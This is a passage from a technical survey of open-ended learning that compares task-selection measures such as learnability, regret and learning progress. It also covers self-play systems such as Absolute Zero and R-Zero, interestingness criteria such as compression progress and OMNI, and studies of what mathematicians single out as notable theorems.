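| Half learned | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Possible, never yet solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learnability score is the same at success rates of 0.05 and 0.95, so it can't distinguish a nearly impossible task from a nearly mastered one. Learning progress can separate them when the success rate on one is rising, but it would not help if the learner were stuck at 0.05.

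A coin toss always gets the highest possible learnability score, although there is nothing to learn. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of regret, which can favour the more random tasks in environments with a lot of chance. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks with a pass-or-fail result.

No measure in the table distinguishes the last two rows. True regret would be 1 for the possible task and 0 for the impossible one, but computing it requires knowing whether a solution exists, and the learner can't determine that from its own failures.

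### What the regret estimates selected

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether the usual estimates of regret pick out levels a learner can sometimes solve. For a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across its success rates and compared the scores on each. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that it also gave high priority to levels the robot had already mastered. Both estimates depend on the robot's predictions of its own returns, which the researchers suspect are poor because the robot sees little of its surroundings.

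Their alternative tests the learner on thousands of random levels, stores those with the highest $p(1-p)$ and mixes them with random levels in training. To compare methods, they drew 10,000 random solvable levels and tested each trained agent on the levels where it did worst. Their agents did better on these than agents trained with estimated regret, both on the single-robot task and on a standard set of grid worlds. On the single-robot task, average success across all the levels was about the same for every method, so the benefit there was mostly on each agent's worst levels.

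They also ranked levels by $1-p$, using only levels known to be solvable. In a pass-or-fail task this approximates true regret, and it worked about as well as $p(1-p)$. Without the restriction to solvable levels it did badly, because impossible levels ranked highest. Regret itself therefore seems a reasonable criterion if something other than the learner can check which levels are solvable, but such a check is easy in a maze and rarely available elsewhere.

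*TRACED* (2025) still uses regret but estimates it differently, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts $p(1-p)$, citing Rutherford and colleagues' results.

### PowerPlay: a new task together with its solution

All these measures rank tasks that something else has supplied. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a program that invents a task and learns to solve it in the same step. Let $s_{i-1}$ be the present solver and $T_1,\dots,T_{i-1}$ the tasks it has learned. PowerPlay searches for a new task $T_i$ and a modified solver $s_i$ that meet three conditions:

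1. $s_{i-1}$ cannot solve $T_i$.
2. $s_i$ can solve $T_i$.
3. $s_i$ can still solve $T_1,\dots,T_{i-1}$.

It then adds the task to its repertoire and starts again from $s_i$. A new task may also be an old one with a tighter limit on time or memory.

PowerPlay looks for the simplest such task, meaning the first one its search finds and validates. In one version, the search runs through small candidate programs, each of which must invent a task, modify the solver and demonstrate the three conditions. A candidate with prior probability $P$ may run for $P\cdot t$ steps, and if none succeeds, $t$ doubles. If each extra bit of length halves the probability, a 10-bit candidate gets eight times as many steps as a 13-bit one. An early task might be to copy the input to the output. This counts as new only once, and similar tasks stop counting as new as soon as the solver can do them without further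 change.

Every task in PowerPlay includes a procedure for deciding whether the solver has succeeded. When PowerPlay accepts a task, it has therefore shown that the solver can produce a correct solution. But the time spent on validation counts against a task, so the search favours tasks that are quick to check.

One worry is that PowerPlay could keep inventing trivial tasks for ever, giving each an unused part of the solver. Schmidhuber replies that the solver will eventually run out of storage and have to reuse code across tasks, and that reuse will often be the quicker option well before then. He says that experiments are needed to examine this. Even if he is right, reusing code would not by itself make the tasks less trivial.

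The designer chooses beforehand the possible solvers, the language for describing tasks, the prior probabilities of candidate programs, and how large a saving in time or memory must be to count as a new task. The task language affects which tasks the system tries first. If it has a short expression for rotating an image but only a long one for counting objects, PowerPlay will probably try rotation first. The designer can also insert tasks to steer the system in a useful direction.

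### Absolute Zero: correctness from running code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single language model to write programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. When it writes the program, it sees only half of the examples, and the program is tested on the other half.

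The model proposes the program and the inputs, and a Python executor computes the outputs, so each puzzle has a solution. The executor rejects programs that crash, use restricted packages or give different outputs in two runs. The two-run check is only approximate, since a program that returns a random bit would pass half the time. The executor also checks the model's answers to the puzzles.

That leaves the question of which puzzles suit the present model. If $\bar r$ is its success rate over several attempts, the reward for proposing the puzzle is

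$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward for puzzles that the model rarely solves, though Zhao and colleagues say it favours puzzles of moderate difficulty. With ten attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.9, five earn 0.5 and none earns nothing, so a single attempt can decide whether the proposer gets the maximum reward or zero.

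The training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's combined average on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-curated problems scored 48.6. The coding model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from another family, gained only 3.2 points and scored lower than a version trained on curated problems.

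The learnability reward accounted for a small part of the improvement. In a test on a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training the model only to solve puzzles, and prompting it to propose them, raised the average to 45.4. About four-fifths of the gain therefore came from practice on puzzles that the executor had checked, though this is a single comparison on one model.

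A search can lose variety even when its checking is reliable. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the proposer's puzzles became harder during training, but the model's outputs became steadily less varied. The outputs stayed more varied when the researchers stopped training the proposer.

Zhao and colleagues describe the method as using zero data, but people chose the three kinds of puzzle, the prompts, the reward and the programming language, and the base model had already learned from a lot of human writing. The researchers also started the process with one example, a program that returns its input.

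### R-Zero: correctness from agreement

An executor is of little use for questions written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a majority vote. They start with two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's basic reward is

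$$r=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

which is highest when half the answers agree. The Challenger loses some of this reward if its question closely resembles others in the same batch. After this training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those for which between three and seven of its ten answers agree.

The quantity $\hat p$ measures agreement among the Solver's answers, although Huang and colleagues call it the Solver's empirical accuracy. Suppose the Solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 five times, 14 three times and 16 twice. The Challenger gets the full reward, and 12 becomes the label. If the correct answer is 14, training rewards the Solver for the five answers of 12 and not for the three correct ones. The Challenger would get the same reward for these answers if the question were missing a condition and had no answer.

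Huang and colleagues argue that the lower limit of three removes many ambiguous or badly posed questions. When they dropped the filter, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning fell from 31.15 to 26.69. But the filter also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, which would usually have the most reliable labels, so the questions considered best for training have rather doubtful labels.

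The Solver's average mathematics scores improved considerably and then slipped:

| Model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

Larger models peaked later, and all three finished well above where they had started. Huang and colleagues also report that R-Zero scored higher in mathematics than Absolute Zero on all four models they compared. The comparison is weak evidence of how voting compares with execution, because R-Zero trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code.

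The labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. According to VentureBeat, their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as judged by a stronger language model. The 4-billion-parameter model still improved during those rounds, so a Solver can evidently learn from labels even when about a third of them are wrong. The falling accuracy may well have contributed to the later decline, but the timing alone is not enough to show that it did.

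### Later work on majority votes

Several papers from 2026 examine how a wrong majority answer reinforces itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that train on their own majority answers to existing questions. The share of wrong majorities rises sharply as questions get harder. Once a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more likely, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The paper's remedy is to give extra weight to answers that an external tool has verified.

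*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on competition problems for which almost none of its majority answers were correct. Its answers to each problem converged until nearly all were the same, and its accuracy fell to zero. Agreement was a useless guide here because the problems were far too hard for the model from the beginning.

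Self-labeling can work when the problems suit the model. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of a model's own labels rose over three rounds, even as the method selected harder problems. Those problems came from an existing collection, whereas R-Zero's Challenger was rewarded for generating questions on which the Solver's answers disagreed. This difference might explain why label accuracy rose in one and fell in the other, although no experiment has isolated its effect. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on images and text without outside data, reports scores still rising in the fifth round, so an early decline isn't inevitable.

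*Tempo-Zero* (2026) compares voting and execution most directly. It generates questions about videos from simulated scenes, so a program can compute the correct answers. Across 7,420 sets of answers, a majority vote would have given the wrong label 52.5% of the time. The error rate was 48.2% for the larger model and 56.8% for the smaller one. Training on the computed labels raised the larger model's accuracy on held-out questions from 25.9% to 42.8%.

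Repetitive questions, like bad labels, can stall self-play. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that R-Zero's penalty for similar questions compares them only within a batch and only by their wording. The Challenger can therefore repeat old questions in later rounds, or reword questions that require the same reasoning. This is the descriptor problem again, with wording as the descriptor. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tries to steer the Challenger by showing it a few human-written examples, so people are again suggesting what to ask. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study that attributes lasting self-play to control over which problems enter the training set and to a reward tied to something outside the model. When either failed, self-play usually collapsed.

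### Tasks that become useful later

Suppose a robot cannot open doors. Its success rate on a maze full of doors is zero, so $p(1-p)$ and learning progress are also zero. If the robot later learns to open doors on another task, the same maze could be among the best available for training. A system that had discarded the maze would have to generate it again.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* contains a way to state this precisely. Let $L^{B}_{\mathcal L}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search can find within budget $B$, using the concepts and operations in a language $\mathcal L$. If the search finds none, the length is infinite. A new primitive $\pi$ makes the task feasible when

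$$L^{B}_{\mathcal L}(f)=\infty \quad\text{and}\quad L^{B}_{\mathcal L\cup\{\pi\}}(f)<\infty.$$

In the maze, $\pi$ is the ability to open a door. "Unsolvable" here means unsolvable with the present vocabulary and budget, either of which can change.

Absolute Zero partly allows for such tasks. It stores every valid prediction puzzle, including those that earned the proposer no reward, and may later use them as examples for new proposals or to fill an incomplete training batch. Unsolved puzzles are worth storing because the executor has already established that they have solutions. R-Zero has no such assurance, so it would have to keep the question without a trustworthy label and hold another vote once the Solver had improved.

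Retesting stored tasks takes a lot of compute. With 100,000 unsolved tasks and ten attempts at each, one pass takes a million attempts, most of which will fail again. Somebody has to decide how often to retest and which tasks to drop, and a record of zero successes doesn't help with either decision.

Retesting also requires knowing what success would look like. *Beyond Fixed Representations* contrasts a drug candidate with the concept of entropy. The drug may need years of trials, but the standard it must meet is known. Entropy is a case of the verifier gap because its value depended on later theories and technologies. The paper refers to the old idea of the "usefulness of the useless" and suggests maintaining populations of explorers that keep apparently worthless concepts until a use appears. It reports no experiment with such a population. Almost any discarded idea might prove useful one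 day, so the explorers would still need some basis for choosing which to keep.

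## What counts as interesting

A task can be new and learnable and still may not be worth learning. Zhang and colleagues, who developed OMNI, give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly different patterns. Each arrangement is new, and the agent's success rate rises with practice, so the task would pass tests of both novelty and learnability. But there are infinitely many such arrangements, so the agent may never move on to anything else.

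Researchers have tried to exclude such tasks with formulas for diversity, surprise or curiosity. Zhang and colleagues argue that these formulas break down when a search optimises them, because the search finds output that fits the formula but doesn't serve its purpose. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They instead ask a language model what people would find interesting. An older approach judges interestingness by how much the learner's own understanding improves, and a recent one infers it from the theorems mathematicians have chosen to highlight.

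### Compression progress

A good explanation makes data shorter to describe. Newton's law of gravity, for example, replaces much detail about falling apples with a short formula. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) builds a theory of curiosity on this idea. Its agent stores everything it has observed and keeps searching for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. A reinforcement-learning program then chooses actions to maximize the expected value of this reward.

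If $O(t)$ is the state of the observer at time $t$, and $B(D,O(t))$ measures how compactly that observer can encode the data $D$, the interestingness of $D$ is

$$I(D,O(t))\sim\frac{\partial B(D,O(t))}{\partial t}.$$

Schmidhuber calls $B$ subjective beauty. Data are beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting while the description is still getting shorter. (His definition makes beauty proportional to the number of bits needed, which gets the sign wrong, but his examples leave no doubt that fewer bits mean more beauty.)

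Rewarding an agent for finding shorter descriptions of what it sees deals with random noise. A thousand frames of a screen with 200 random dots need about 200,000 bits, and no encoding will reliably shorten them, so the agent earns nothing by watching. It earns almost nothing from a dark screen either, because that is easy to describe from the start. If the screen instead cycles through the same ten random frames, it looks like noise at first and also takes 200,000 bits. Once the agent notices the cycle, it needs only 2,000 bits for the ten frames and a few more for the rule. It earns a reward of nearly 198,000 bits and then loses interest.

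Compression progress follows the same principle as learning progress, which measures changes in a success rate. But compression progress needs no tasks or test of success, and it can apply to anything the agent can record.

What counts as progress depends on the observer's compressor. An agent that couldn't detect cycles would find the repeating ten-frame screen as dull as static. Schmidhuber points out that no general method finds the shortest program for given data, so every real agent has a particular compressor that misses some patterns, and a designer has to choose which one to use.

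The formula also cannot distinguish important regularities from trivial ones, because it rewards only the number of bits saved. Suppose an agent has stored a billion bits of video of patterned wallpaper and a million bits of video of falling objects. A trick that shortens the wallpaper data by 1% saves ten million bits. A perfect theory of gravity could save at most one million, so the agent would receive at least ten times as much reward for the wallpaper trick.

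An agent that has learned the general structure of wallpaper, or of silverware arrangements, needs few extra bits for each new example, so its reward should shrink. This partly protects against rewarding trivia when the trivia share a structure that the compressor can find. It doesn't help much if the world contains endless unrelated small regularities, each of which takes some work to learn and leads to no further discoveries.

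Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent solve later problems, and he acknowledges that this ignores the ways curiosity might do harm. He proposes building curiosity into the agent because computing time is limited and useful rewards are often rare. But when time is limited, studying trivia such as wallpaper leaves the agent less time to study gravity.

Another difficulty is that the formula measures the agent's current progress, but the agent has to decide what to study next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, examine when past progress is a guide to future progress. They prove, under idealised assumptions about how the data arise, that expected future progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was. An agent should presumably lose interest fairly quickly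 in data that have stopped yielding progress. How quickly depends on the assumptions, since for the same history, expected discovery is quadratically greater under one prior over possible explanations than under another. They report supporting experiments in three models of computation. The result could help an agent decide when to move on, but an agent that had recently made a breakthrough about wallpaper would still keep studying it.

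### OMNI: asking a language model

People often write about what interests or bores them, and language models train on that writing. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected a language model to have absorbed some human judgement about which tasks are worth learning, even though nobody has managed to express that judgement as a formula.

OMNI first gives each task a weight based on learning progress. It then gives the language model a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well, the tasks it might practise, and a few examples of how to choose. The model predicts which tasks people would find interesting to learn next. If the model classifies a task as boring, OMNI multiplies that task's weight by 0.001. It then picks tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

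Zhang and colleagues first tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They took 15 tasks from the game and called them interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks, which required larger quantities of the same things, such as two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. An agent that chose tasks uniformly at random would make about nine-tenths of its attempts on these impossible tasks. Choosing tasks by learning progress removes the impossible ones, because the agent's success rate on them never changes, but keeps the boring ones. If all 105 remaining tasks showed equal progress, the 15 interesting ones would get 14% of the practice. If the language model also labeled every task correctly, they would get more than 99%.

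They also used AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen, and BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "go to a ball, then open a door".

| Result (median of ten runs) | Uniform choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: all tasks learned | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
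| BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a success rate of 0.2 in the first two environments and above 0.6 in the kitchen. In Crafter, OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks than the agent that used learning progress alone, although it rarely practised them. This is probably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood needs little extra skill to collect five.

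To test the language model's verdicts, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with an "oracle", a set of correct answers they supplied themselves. Agents trained with the oracle did hardly any better. This is good evidence that the models they used, GPT-3 and GPT-4, could distinguish interesting tasks from boring ones in the way the researchers had in mind.

The distinction was fairly easy, though, because the boring tasks were all redundant. In the main test, they repeated the interesting ones. In two further tests, they were combinations of interesting tasks, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, or rewordings, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The experiments don't show whether the model could choose well between two quite different skills when only one would prove worth having.

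In the kitchen, GPT-4 also invented the tasks. When the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple, GPT-4 suggested picking up the knife, slicing the potato with it and locating the coffee machine. It wrote each task as a sequence of states that a program could check, such as the potato being visible and then sliced. The two comparison methods used random sequences of up to ten states, most of which were too hard for the agent. OMNI's large advantage in the kitchen may therefore come mainly from GPT-4's ability to propose feasible tasks, which involves judging difficulty more than interest.

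A language model might even identify a task as within reach before the learner has succeeded at it. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that handles delicate objects well but has never peeled an egg successfully. Its success rate of zero gives no sign that the task is possible, but a language model could infer from the agent's other skills that the agent only needs more attempts. Their early results on this are encouraging.

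Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their method. They expect that if someone trained a task generator to produce tasks that the language model rates as interesting, the ratings would eventually stop tracking what is interesting. They propose to keep correcting the model with new human judgements, so people would have to remain involved for as long as the search ran.

### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as well

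OMNI chose tasks within worlds that other people had built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the worlds too.

Each round starts from a random task in the archive. The program retrieves the most similar tasks, including successes and failures, and a language model uses them to propose a new task in ordinary language. In a second request, the model turns the proposal into Python code, with functions that set up the world, advance it, calculate the reward and decide when an attempt is over. For a bridge with moving segments, the code has to build the bridge, put the robot at one end, move the segments, reward progress across the bridge and stop the attempt if the robot falls off. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times.

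A language model then judges interestingness a second time, by comparing the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. Faldor and colleagues say they do this because the model that proposes tasks is given only a small part of the archive, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one. They compare the process to a researcher having an idea after reading a few papers and then searching the literature to find out whether it is new. The program discards tasks that fail the check and trains an agent on those that pass. A success detector decides whether the agent has completed the task. If it hasn't, the program revises the task, and if the agent still fails after a limited number of revisions, the program stores the task as a failure. These stored failures help the language model estimate what the agent can do.

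Because the model writes the reward function, it can make different tasks from the same scene. Given a robot, a ball and a moving target, it can reward the robot for hitting the target with the ball or for steering the ball around the target. In principle, OMNI-EPIC could produce any task that a computer can simulate, because Python can express any computation. In the experiments, Faldor and colleagues restricted it to one physics simulator, PyBullet, and mainly to a robot that could wait, move forward or back, turn either way and jump.

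In POET, the researchers wrote one reward function and one pass mark for every course. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes a reward for each task, so tasks can have definitions of success that nobody specified. This also creates a new source of error. If the reward for a bridge task counts movement in any direction, a robot could earn a high reward by driving in circles, so a separate test of success is needed. People still supplied the simulator, the robot, the first tasks in the archive and the prompts used to request interesting tasks.

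### Do language models narrow what a search explores?

A language model learns which ideas count as interesting from what people have already written. A search that relies on it may therefore favour ideas like those people found interesting in the past, and reject a promising idea because nobody has yet had a reason to write about it. Most of the evidence for this is indirect, because it concerns the ideas language models produce rather than how they judge other ideas.

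Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real chatbot requests that had no single right answer. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each, and converted the answers into lists of numbers to measure their similarity. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. These models' 1,250 metaphors for time formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

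Using several models adds less variety than one might expect. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For one request, two models from the same company wrote the same motto. A sampling method designed to increase variety helped somewhat, but 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

These figures need a human comparison, which this part of the study lacks. Random pairs from the whole pool of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers to the same request are bound to be more alike than that because they share a subject. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairs only give a sense of the scale. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

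In one part of the study, 25 people judged each item, either rating an answer or choosing between two, for 31,250 judgements in all. Language models and other automated judges matched the human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar quality overall. This is a concern for OMNI, which reduces taste to a single verdict of interesting or boring. The verdict is probably most reliable for tasks that nearly everyone would call dull, such as collecting a tenth piece of wood, and least reliable for unusual ideas that some people would find fascinating.

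Ideas can be good individually but lack variety as a set. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, ideas from language models got higher ratings on average than human ones and were seven times as likely to rank in the best 10%. Judges considered them only slightly less novel, but as a set they were significantly less diverse. This may not matter to a company that wants one good product, but an open-ended search depends on many different stepping stones. Better prompts may not be enough. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompting made individual ideas more novel, while the ideas of different models stayed similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

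*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on scientific ideas. Tang and Yang gave AI agents sets of five related papers and asked for a new research idea. They combined five ways of organising the agents with five language models, from an 8-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4, and obtained 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. They asked for novelty in every prompt, and in one they demanded ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

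| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

In the first row, the human papers are the starting papers. In the other two rows, they are later papers that cite at least one starting paper. Tang and Yang also found that the AI ideas were closer to human papers with fewer citations.

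The first comparison is the fairest, and its gap is modest, at about 7.5%. The gap appeared in all of the 12 scientific fields except mathematics. Combining models didn't close it, since the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570. GPT-5.4 produced the most concentrated ideas of the five models, so these results don't suggest that a stronger model would automatically explore more widely.

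The gap in distance is larger, but part of it may come from the method. Tang and Yang compare each idea with the average of all five starting papers. An AI agent received all five, but a human paper needed to cite only one, perhaps in passing, and could be mainly about something else. Ideas score higher on the keyword measure when they match what people studied the following year, so an agent with an original research programme could also score badly.

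How the agents were organised affected this distance more than which language model they used. A single request produced ideas at a distance of 0.265, while Agent Laboratory, in which several agents discuss a proposal, reached 0.382. Agent Laboratory was also the only design whose prompt called for something unlike anything seen before, yet its ideas were the most concentrated of the five designs, at 0.541. Its ideas were further from the starting papers but did not spread in more directions, which suggests that a request for novelty can push many ideas the same way.

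*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) suggests that language models often combine a prominent technical concept with a related one, while human researchers are more likely to make a narrower change, such as replacing a component that keeps failing or separating two mechanisms that others have confused.

None of this proves that OMNI's filter would narrow a long search. In Crafter, the model only judged tasks from a fixed list, and a model can rate a good idea highly even if it would never have generated it. OMNI-EPIC is at greater risk of narrowing because it uses language models both to propose tasks and to judge them. Comparing each proposal with the archive should remove some repetition, but a model that produces similar ideas may also fail to detect the similarity. A direct test would be to run the same long search with several different judges and compare what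 each one discarded.

### What mathematicians single out

A language model's judgments of what is interesting indirectly reflect human choices, which in mathematics can be studied directly. Discovery programs since AM and Eurisko have relied on their designers' ideas of what makes a result interesting, and recent ones mostly use a single criterion, such as the length of a proof relative to its statement. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) compares several such criteria with the theorems that mathematicians put forward.

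His main source is Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people write for the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks every proof. It contains 237,115 theorems after he excludes automatically generated and purely technical ones. He uses three signs that somebody considered a theorem important:

- Contributors list 3,205 theorems as main results in the documentation of their own files.
- Four curated lists link to certain theorems. One of these lists contains 100 famous theorems, and another covers an undergraduate curriculum.
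- The documentation refers to 1,684 theorems by name, as with Fermat's little theorem.

Gangloff treats each of these practices as a separate evaluator. He describes a theorem $x$ by a list of features $\varphi(x)$. They include the size of the statement, the length of the proof relative to it, the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem, the range of subfields those results come from, and how surprising a language model finds the statement. The value of $x$ to evaluator $c$ is the weighted sum

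$$I_c(x)=\langle w_c,\varphi(x)\rangle,$$

where the weights $w_c$ record how much that evaluator cares about each feature. Nobody reports such weights, so Gangloff estimates them from the theorems each evaluator singled out, on the assumption that more interesting theorems are more likely to be chosen.

He measures success by the AUROC, here the chance that a score ranks a theorem the evaluator singled out above another theorem from the same subfield. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

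| What the score uses | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| All features known once the proof exists | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All these features and the rating together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

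The combined features work better than any single criterion. Proof length alone, for example, is not enough, because a routine calculation can take a long time to prove, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

The features also beat the language model in this table, but they had an advantage because many of them describe the proof, and the model was given only the statement. Gangloff repeated the test on about 24,000 theorems and gave the model the proofs as well. The model then matched the features on main results and named theorems, within the margin of error, and beat them by 0.045 on the curated lists. He attributes that lead to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and survey, which no feature of an individual theorem can capture. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, dates from 2024 and was not trained on these choices, whereas Gangloff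 fitted the features' weights to them. A newer or specially trained model might well do better.

Gangloff hid the theorems' names from the model to make famous results harder to recognise. He also tested it on 1,418 papers that appeared after its release, where the task was to pick out the theorems that authors stated in their introductions. It did slightly better on these than on older papers, so memory of the papers doesn't seem to explain its success. The model also clearly outperformed the features on ordinary research papers, where most links between results are implicit. On 20,144 older papers, it scored 0.669, compared with 0.626 for features of the proof and 0.529 for features of the statement.

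### How much of the taste is shared

To find out whether the evaluators value the same things, Gangloff splits each set of weights into two parts, $w_c=w_0+\delta_c$. The shared part $w_0$ is the same for everyone, and $\delta_c$ is what remains of the evaluator's own taste. He then ranks the theorems with $w_0$ alone and calculates how much of the predictive signal survives:

$$s_c=\frac{\text{AUROC}_c(w_0)-\tfrac12}{\text{AUROC}_c(w_c)-\tfrac12}.$$

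For main results, the score falls from 0.783 to 0.758, so the shared weights keep $0.258/0.283$, or 91%, of the signal above chance. The figure is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. The shared weights give higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, especially if they depend on a long chain of results from several subfields and differ from what was already in the library.

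These percentages mean that the evaluators chose similar kinds of theorem, as far as Gangloff's features can express the similarity, not that they mostly chose the same theorems. Any two evaluators agreed on only 3% to 10% of the theorems that either had singled out. Anything the features can't express, such as elegance, is missing from both the numerator and the denominator of each percentage.

Gangloff found no sign that taste differs between areas of mathematics, though he had expected it to. Giving each subfield its own weights made predictions slightly worse. Individual authors did have their own preferences, which were stable across the two halves of their papers but small compared with the preferences they shared.

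Some of the shared taste also holds outside Mathlib. In the library of Metamath, another proof assistant, Mathlib's weights predicted which theorems belong to the list of 100 famous ones almost as well as Metamath's own weights (0.769 versus 0.778). But Mathlib's weights scored 0.416, worse than guessing, on Metamath results whose names do not refer to a person, such as the commutative law. These are mostly elementary laws that need little proof, and people name them for other reasons.

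Gangloff calls the evaluators' agreement intersubjective because they all have much the same education, and their agreement may reflect what they have learned to value together. Theorems also attract attention for reasons other than interest. Famous authors get more citations, and teachers may choose a result because it is easy to prove in class. An agent that used these weights would inherit such habits along with whatever real judgement the weights reflect.

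### Variants and new definitions

Adding later use to the other features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. This suggests that an agent that has to decide immediately whether to keep a theorem loses little by not waiting to see who uses it. The evidence is weaker for main results, because contributors list them in the same file as the theorems, probably before most of the later use has happened. Curated lists and names provide a better test, since people can add them years later. Gangloff also trained the weights on earlier versions of the lists and ranked the theorems that were not yet on them. Theorems that curators added over the next two and a half years typically ranked above 87% to 89% of the others.

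An open-ended search, however, spends much of its time comparing small variations on what it already has. Gangloff tested this case by having a language model write dull variants of 1,467 notable results, for example by weakening them or restricting them to a special case. The features ranked the original above its variants in 62% of groups, compared with 26% for random choice. But this result depended on how surprising each statement was given the preceding text in the file, which somebody had written to lead up to the original. Without this clue, the features succeeded in only 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice. They also tended to rank the special cases above the original theorems. The weights can separate notable theorems from ordinary lemmas, but they would be a poor guide for a search that makes small changes.

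They are weaker still on new concepts. Mathlib's contributors also mark 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main ones. Features available when someone writes a definition predict these with an AUROC of only 0.609, and the language model scores 0.549. Weights learned from theorems score 0.522, close to guessing. Later use is the best predictor, at 0.677. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible.

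*Beyond Fixed Representations* calls this problem the verifier gap, and the results here quantify it. Attention is an imperfect measure of a definition's worth, and people may mark a definition as important partly because they already use it often. Even so, neither the features nor the language model could predict at the start which concepts would matter. Gangloff suggests that an agent keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. Somebody would have to decide how long to keep them, as with stored unsolved tasks.

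## Whether fixed criteria limit open-endedness

New definitions were the hardest case for Gangloff, because little at the start shows which ones will matter. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang argue from this kind of difficulty that open-ended innovation needs an evaluator that can extend itself, and that a better generator of candidates will not make up for a fixed evaluator.

### The argument in four steps

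1. Open-ended innovation needs new primitives, the basic concepts, operations and measurements in which people or programs write solutions.
2. Some of a primitive's value lies in tasks that nobody can state until the primitive exists.
3. A fixed evaluator scores only what it can express.
4. A fixed evaluator will therefore discard some of the most valuable primitives.

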